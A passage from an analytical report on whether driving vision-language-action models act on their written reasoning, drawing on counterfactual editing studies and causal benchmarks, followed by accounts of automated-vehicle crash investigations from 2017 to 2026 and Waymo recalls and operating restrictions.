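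In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) started with a less direct test. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning and trained models on different parts of it. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. A model given only the motion and navigation instructions as text, with no images or reasoning, did as well as or better than the full model. This resembles the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues found, since a car's recent motion predicts its next motion well.

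Song and colleagues compared models that had been trained differently, so their results show that a model can learn to plan well without reasoning. The results do not show whether a model that writes reasons uses them, because testing that requires changing the reasons inside a single trained model.

### Rewriting the reasons

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) replaced the explanations that three models generated in a driving simulator and kept the other inputs fixed. In tests of single predictions, they also kept the random numbers fixed. As a check, they fed each model its own explanation through the same procedure, and the predicted path did not change.

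ORION at first seemed the most faithful of the models. Its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. The researchers then took an explanation that had made it brake and inserted it elsewhere, which shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.437 m over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much as the real explanation. ORION's text therefore affected its path, but the meaning of the text had little influence.

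Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to R1 with more training, showed the opposite pattern. Its text and path agreed less often, partly because the model kept writing that the car should brake after it had already slowed to a crawl, but editing the text changed the path. Inserting a sentence about a car that was not there shortened the predicted two-second path by 0.391 m, and inserting an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 m. When the false sentence stayed in place throughout a simulated drive, the car had covered 20.1 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

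On an empty suburban road, the model described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and failed to finish in any of four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished all four times. In this case, the false expectations in the model's explanation did affect its driving.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures are probably upper limits, because Alpamayo was trained on real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar. A model that interprets the images poorly may rely more on the text. They also found that the text had less influence when an obstacle was visually prominent.

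Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recordings of real roads. Any change of wording may disturb a model a little, so they measured how much further the path moved after each edit than after a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The distances below are averages over the whole path:

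| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the explanatory text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. In Alpamayo-R1, deleting the text had a clear effect, but replacing it with filler of the same length had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. Some of the benefit that the stress test found from writing explanations may therefore come from having tokens in that position, regardless of their meaning.

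Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most to changes in the meaning of its explanation, but deleting the explanation changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did. In most of these scenes, the model apparently did not need the explanation to plan its path, although a false explanation could still change the path.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, since even the most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Nguyen and colleagues call the same model's reasoning strongly causal. The results are more compatible than these descriptions suggest, since both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasoning more than R1 does, and that ORION largely ignores it. The studies differed in how familiar the images were and used different baselines to judge the size of the effect.

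A model can be right to respond weakly to false text. If the text describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe car ignores the text. An explanation should change the path when it adds something true that is not obvious from the images, such as the child who may follow the ball. None of these edits tested that case, so they show how much text can change a car's path but not whether the model gives the text the right weight.

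### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also looked at unedited outputs in which the explanation said the car would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. AutoVLA is therefore another model whose explanations match its actions well, even though editing the explanations has little effect on the actions.

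The Alpamayo figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers compared the end of the path with the direction the car was pointing at the start. If a road bends to the right and the car moves half a metre to the left within its lane, the path still ends on the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) instead compare the path with the lane it follows. They found that automatic judges were better at spotting mismatches with this information than with coordinates alone.

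Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 explanations, each with its path, from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives. People first judged whether each explanation was reliable, meaning that the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning made sense. One hundred explanations passed, and in 74 of those the path carried out the stated manoeuvre, so the model gave a reliable explanation and acted on it in about half of all cases. One person did most of the labelling. The researchers chose the cases to cover many kinds of scene, so the share in ordinary driving may be higher.

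Where the explanation was reliable, paths that did not match it were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). The researchers therefore propose using such mismatches as an alarm, but this alarm would have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations.

The reliability of the explanations also varied with the task. They were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following a vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Cummings's scheme would predict this, since changing lanes or yielding requires judging gaps and other drivers' intentions, while lane keeping is mostly skill.

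Of the 50 unreliable explanations, 43 contained claims that the images did not support, such as placing a car ahead when it was in the next lane, and only 6 were illogical. Most of this model's bad reasoning therefore began with a false premise about what was in front of the car. Yu, Sun and colleagues argue in their survey that the main obstacle to automated driving is shifting from perception to reasoning, although they add that perception is not solved.

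Manalu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether a model bases its explanation on the scene. They erased the object that each explanation had named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning it. Models did worse in the counting experiments, where they often reported the usual number of legs regardless of the picture. In the driving tests, however, the newly planned path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new explanation.

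### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with direct questions about causes in 850 driving scenes. The questions distinguish objects that affect the car now, objects that could soon affect it, and objects that are only visible. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car now, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing could affect it within half a second by stepping out, and a van parked off to one side is irrelevant. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels, and some require the model to draw the path the car would take if something in the scene were different.

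The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below the 46% or so expected from guessing, given that five-sixths of the questions offer two answers and the rest offer four. Ten of the models were built for driving, and that training lowered performance, with driving models scoring 2 to 34 percentage points below the general models they were based on. A model may therefore lose some of the general knowledge that was the reason for using a language model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the spread to the design of the driving training, not to model size.

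Models that answered the causal questions well were no better at predicting the altered paths. Many either overreacted to the change or drew the same path as before. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship between the two skills. Another limitation is that software constructed the correct paths, because nobody can record what a driver would have done if a green light had been red.

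Training can strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to meaning than R1 did in both editing studies, and Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the difference. But Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite a study by Foutter and colleagues in which reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths while its explanations stayed the same or got worse. One proposed remedy, described in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), is a separate network that scores how faithful each explanation is, with the scores used to reward the model. This network was trained on driving in the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

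### Novelty and time pressure separately

A driver who meets something unfamiliar has to understand the situation and do so quickly. Tests outside driving can separate these two demands. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the game waits for each move. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every model to the games in the same way. It reached 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

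This counts strongly against the view that learned systems cannot work out an unfamiliar goal. The gap between the two scores also shows that the software around a model can matter a lot. But players of these games can experiment and think without a time limit, and their mistakes hurt nobody. The games test Cummings's claim about novelty without the rapid growth in uncertainty that she considers most dangerous.

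*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests language models in games that keep running while the model thinks, so a good answer can arrive too late. It compares agents that answer quickly after limited reasoning with agents that plan at length. Even leading models of the time struggled with both approaches. The fast agents missed consequences that took more thought to foresee, and the slow ones planned for a situation that had already changed. An agent that ran both kinds of reasoning at once did better than either alone, and its advantage grew as the games became harder and faster.

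That result supports the division into fast and slow components that Waymo describes, but a game has simple rules and provides the exact position of everything. A car has to work out positions from its sensor data, and most of the unreliable explanations in the Alpamayo tests went wrong at that step.

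## Crash investigations, 2017 to 2026

When an automated vehicle crashes, its logs usually record what the software detected, what it predicted and what it did next, so investigators can often find the step where a failure began. Two US federal agencies do much of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and investigates possible defects. Companies sometimes commission their own reports.

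### Las Vegas, November 2017

On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle built by the French company Navya carried members of the public around downtown Las Vegas for the first time. It followed a mapped loop and had no steering wheel or pedals, but an attendant rode along to supervise. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes what happened when the shuttle turned into a street where a delivery truck was backing into an alley:

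1. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 m and tracked it continuously.
2. At 30 m the shuttle began to slow down. Its program told it to stop 3 m from any obstacle in its path.
3. At 3.1 m, when the shuttle had almost stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.
4. The truck kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm.
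5. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre struck it. Nobody was hurt.

The truck driver had seen the shuttle and knew it was automated. He told investigators he assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away, so he turned his attention to the other side, where a pedestrian was in the alley. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room.

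It also cited the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control as a contributing cause. The hand-held controller, which could steer the shuttle and sound its horn, was in an enclosed storage space. Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be positioned to take control if needed. The attendant said he thought about moving the shuttle but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis later told its attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip.

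Cummings cites this crash as an example of software that could not infer what another driver expected. The NTSB's account supports her on the main point, since the truck driver expected more room than the shuttle left him. A bus driver who saw a long truck swinging back into an alley would probably have stopped further away, and might have sounded the horn or reversed when the truck kept coming. At 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, a vehicle can back up about 10 m in eleven seconds if the road behind is clear.

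The crash is poor evidence about machine learning because a fixed rule determined where the shuttle stopped. The emergency stop button also turns off the motor and applies the brakes, so the shuttle could not have moved away by itself during those eleven seconds, however good its software was. Any failure of inference by the software came earlier, when it stopped so close to the truck. The truck driver was also reasoning top-down when he wrongly predicted the shuttle's behaviour from his experience of traffic.

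### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her as the car approached at about 44 mph:

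| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
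| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its type. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

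Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 m sideways in half a second, so two measurements half a second apart are enough to show that she is crossing. But if the label changes from "vehicle" to "unknown object" between them, the software no longer uses the first measurement and again has only one position, which is not enough to show movement.

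The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the system assigned them no goal. It could sometimes predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

A human driver would not have needed to classify her to predict her path, because something that has moved steadily across the road for several seconds will probably keep going, whether it is a person, a bicycle or a cart. A brick pattern on the median also looked like a footpath, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

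The software in this crash did have expectations, although Cummings's argument would lead one to look for a lack of them. It assumed that bicycles travel along their lanes, and that assumption outweighed the evidence from several seconds of sideways movement. The vision-language models that reported four legs on a five-legged dog made a similar mistake, but the faulty expectation in Uber's car came from how engineers had designed the prediction software.

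### The delay before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this feature action suppression and had added it because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. However, the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

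After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more if she had been in the same place.

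At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, the car was about 48 m from her. It could have stopped in about 42 m within both limits. These figures ignore computing time, but they suggest that the failure to predict her path mattered more than the delay.

Simpler software might also have saved Herzberg. The car had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk with the factory system on. In 17 of them, the car missed her because braking gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the simulation suggests that avoiding this death did not require humanlike reasoning.

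Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber already knew the details of the crash when it made this claim, so the claim is weak evidence about how the new software would handle a different surprise, but it does suggest that ordinary engineering could fix this particular fault.

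The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

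### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and another from the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024) based a study of the crash on both reports and notes that the technical one is redacted. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the account is not independent, but it is still unfavourable to the company.

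According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The other car, one car length ahead in the next lane, hit the woman first. The taxi detected that collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her itself.

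The most serious software errors came afterwards. The woman fell out of view of the lidar used to detect objects, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was, the taxi tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. Pulling over is one way to reach a minimal-risk condition, the safe state a driverless vehicle is meant to enter when it can't continue. According to Fox Business, the taxi moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from recognising this.

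Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

A human driver might not have seen her legs, but one who saw a person land in front of the car, lost sight of her and felt a bump would probably conclude that she was underneath. Of the four crashes, this one fits Cummings's argument best, because the essential fact was hidden but easy to infer from earlier events. At 7.7 mph, a car travels 20 feet in about two seconds, so a remote operator could hardly have understood the situation in time to stop the taxi.

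A Waymo taxi killed a cat in a similar incident in San Francisco in late 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), video shows the cat under the taxi for several seconds before the taxi pulled away, while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. A driver could have inferred this from the woman's behaviour without seeing the cat.

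A hand-written rule could supply the inference that Cruise's taxi failed to make, but only if somebody thinks of the rule before the crash. For example, the rule could require the car to stay where it is if a tracked pedestrian disappears close to the front of the car and the car then detects any impact.

Cruise also states that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The suspension was therefore not simply a judgment on the software.

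### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto another street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet SUV.

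The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, having left an adjacent 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. It braked, hit the girl near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise taxi, this one stayed in its lane after the impact. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb.

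Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The company also told the Los Angeles Times that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

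If both drivers braked at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the taxi would have needed about 3.6 m of braking to reach 6 mph, and the human about 1.3 m to reach 14 mph. The difference of 2.3 m takes about 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 mph, so Waymo's claim implies that its car started braking about that much earlier than an attentive person would have. That is plausible for a computer that monitors every direction, and it would have made the impact much less severe.

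But the comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. Victor (2021) presents Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, along with a method for estimating when such a driver would respond. A model of this kind can estimate how quickly a person would react at 17 mph, but not whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed past a line of cars outside a school.

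NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo taxi exercised appropriate caution, given the time, the nearby school and the presence of children. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In either case, a driver would have reason to expect that a child might get out.

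Keeping to the lower limit for another few dozen feet could have prevented the contact. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by the same amount whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that starts at 15 mph needs to lose only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped before it reached the girl. It would also have had more room to brake, since it would have travelled less far before the brakes took effect. This calculation relies on Waymo's figures and assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car.

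The collision does not show that the taxi drove badly by ordinary standards. It was traveling 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers might have gone faster. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard. Knowing whether the car slowed to 17 mph because of the school or for some other reason would help show how well its software used the context.

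The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A later Straits Times report on a separate problem, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions the NHTSA investigation into the Santa Monica crash but gives no outcome.

### Where each failure occurred

The crashes involved different parts of the driving system, and most involved more than one. "Hand-written design" here covers the rules and settings that engineers chose, and for Santa Monica the entries can only be open questions:

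| Crash | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Hand-written design | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Tracked the truck correctly | Did not allow for the truck driver's expectation | Stopped too close to the truck | Fixed stopping distance of 3 m | Attendant had no easy access to the controller |
| Tempe | Classification kept changing | Failed to predict that Herzberg would cross | Did not brake in time | Discarded tracking history, no provision for crossings away from crosswalks, one-second delay | Operator distracted, with poor oversight by Uber |
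| San Francisco | Wrong type of impact, wrong lane position, woman's legs not tracked | No failure reported before the impact | Pulled over with the woman underneath | Program to pull over after a side impact | Nobody on board to stop the car |
| Santa Monica | Immediate detection, according to Waymo | Should it have expected a child? | Should it have been slower? | Were its speed rules near schools suitable? | Remote staff helped after the crash |

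In both of its completed investigations, the NTSB listed human failures first in the statement of probable cause, although software contributed to both crashes. One reason is that investigators look for whatever could have prevented an accident, and an alert supervisor can often compensate for bad software. An operator's failure to do so doesn't excuse the software, but describing only the software would wrongly suggest that nothing else could have saved Herzberg.

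In all three crashes with detailed accounts, the system failed to make an inference that many people would have found easy. But none of the crashes shows that learning from data caused the failure. The Las Vegas shuttle followed a fixed rule, and Uber's designers had decided to discard tracking history. Cruise's perception errors could have involved learned components, but pulling over was a programmed response. The crashes are therefore much better evidence that automated vehicles have lacked contextual reasoning than that learned systems must lack it.

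### Mechanism and frequency

A detailed investigation of a single crash can establish that a failure mechanism exists. Uber's logs, for example, show that the software lost track of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her. Investigators can also test an explanation by changing one condition, as Volvo did when it simulated the crash with its own automatic braking system switched on. Pearl calls this level of reasoning "imagining".

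The same case can't show how often the mechanism causes harm. Suppose one fleet wrongly pulls over after one in ten collisions with a pedestrian, and another after one in a thousand. A report on a single such crash could be identical for both. To compare the fleets, an investigator also needs records of the collisions after which the cars correctly stayed put.

These four crashes are also an unusual sample. They attracted attention because somebody died, because a child was involved, or because the technology was new. A car that slows down near a school and meets no child produces no crash report, however well it reasoned. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child. Calculating a rate would also require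 the number of times these cars passed children safely, and comparing that rate with people's would require the same figures for human drivers.

Hindsight also biases crash investigations, because a queue of cars looks like an obvious warning once a child has run out from it. Drivers pass many such queues without incident, and a car that slowed down for every possible warning would rarely move at normal speed. A fair test of whether a system uses context well must therefore include scenes where the danger never materialised.

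The risks an analyst sees depend on which crashes they study. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. An analyst who had studied only those records would have been more likely to worry about other drivers hitting Uber's cars than about an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

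## Recalls and operating bans, 2025 to 2026

All the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so when one makes a mistake, thousands of others would probably make it too. Companies and regulators deal with shared faults through recalls and permit restrictions, often before the fault has injured anyone. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls, and California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The documents behind these decisions contain less about the software than a crash investigation does, but they cover repeated behaviour, which sometimes continued after Waymo had tried to fix it.

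### What each document establishes

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA. The report gives the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, a chronology and a remedy, all in the manufacturer's own words. When NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's June 2026 recall, it asked the company to check that the agency's summary matched the company's records. For an earlier recall, NHTSA required an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy. A recall report is therefore good evidence that the company accepts there is a defect, but NHTSA has not necessarily verified the company's explanation.

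Waymo reported that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect, meaning that all of them ran the faulty software, though most may never have malfunctioned. The word "recall" is also misleading, because Waymo owns the cars and corrects them with software updates. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the taxis stay in service.

NHTSA opens a recall query to find out whether an earlier recall worked. A query shows that incidents continued and that the agency takes them seriously, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

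Regulators decide on permit restrictions themselves, and companies must obey them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a fleet because of how its cars behave, without first identifying which part of the software is at fault.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report about one of its taxis in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the car steered left around a stopped bus, passing near students getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

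Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) comes to this:

1. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.
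3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but then, in Waymo's words, the system "reasoned that it should proceed". An inference about what the bus driver wanted overrode the rule to stop for the stop arm, which should have applied whatever the driver wanted. Inferring intentions is one of the abilities that Cummings finds missing from machine learning, but here the software attempted such an inference and gave it too much weight.

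Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 violations, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that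 Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

NTSB investigators are examining school bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after every car had received the fix. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied in a statement on 23 January that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week (Education Week, 2026). That may well be true, but at 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet that failed once in 10,000 encounters would still commit a violation about every three weeks.

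On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it did so because a majority of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy.

The fix may have prevented many incidents even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, including perhaps 38 weeks of school. Suppose that nearly all the earlier incidents happened in those nine weeks. If the fix then cut the weekly number by three quarters, there would be 9.5 incidents afterwards for every 9 before (38 × ¼ = 9.5), already a majority. A 95% cut would leave only about 2 for every 9. So the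 fix probably did not prevent nearly all the incidents, unless growth in the fleet or better reporting raised the later count.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. The details here come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The magazine obtained hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix.

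Waymo had already programmed its cars to stop and take turns at junctions with dead traffic lights. Many stopped and stayed there instead, as they are designed to do when they can't interpret a situation. They can usually ask remote staff for help, but that day the staff had more requests than they could handle. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

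City officials later learned at public hearings that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, for a combined total of at least 53 hours. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. One taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation by several minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. The company suspended service in the city after Mayor Daniel Lurie demanded it.

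The power cut created the same uncertainty for many cars at once. Stopping would be a sensible precaution for a single car in that situation, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars stopped. Crash and injury counts leave out most of this harm because the cars that blocked the ambulance and the fire engine didn't hit anything.

The rule for a dead traffic light is familiar, but applying it takes some judgment. Drivers at a large junction have to work out whose turn it is from small movements of the other cars, and some drivers ignore the rule. The records don't show whether Waymo's cars failed to recognise the dead lights or recognised them but couldn't decide when to go. The mayor's office has since concluded that the taxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it now keeps them away from large events.

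### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it away (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries (Geo News, *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue*, 2026).

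People also find it hard to judge the depth of water from its surface. A driver may use the height of a kerb, the wheels of a parked car or the memory of a dip in the road to estimate it, which is knowledge-based reasoning in Cummings's scheme. But the Waymo car had already identified the water as possibly impassable, so a simple rule to stop would have been enough. Slowing down makes sense if the car uses the time to get a better view and then decides whether to continue. Otherwise it has little value, because deep water can carry off a slow car too.

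Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads likely to flood. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not change how they would respond to it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The pause suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow.

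### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of its cars driving into roadworks the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

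Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo taxi that month when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

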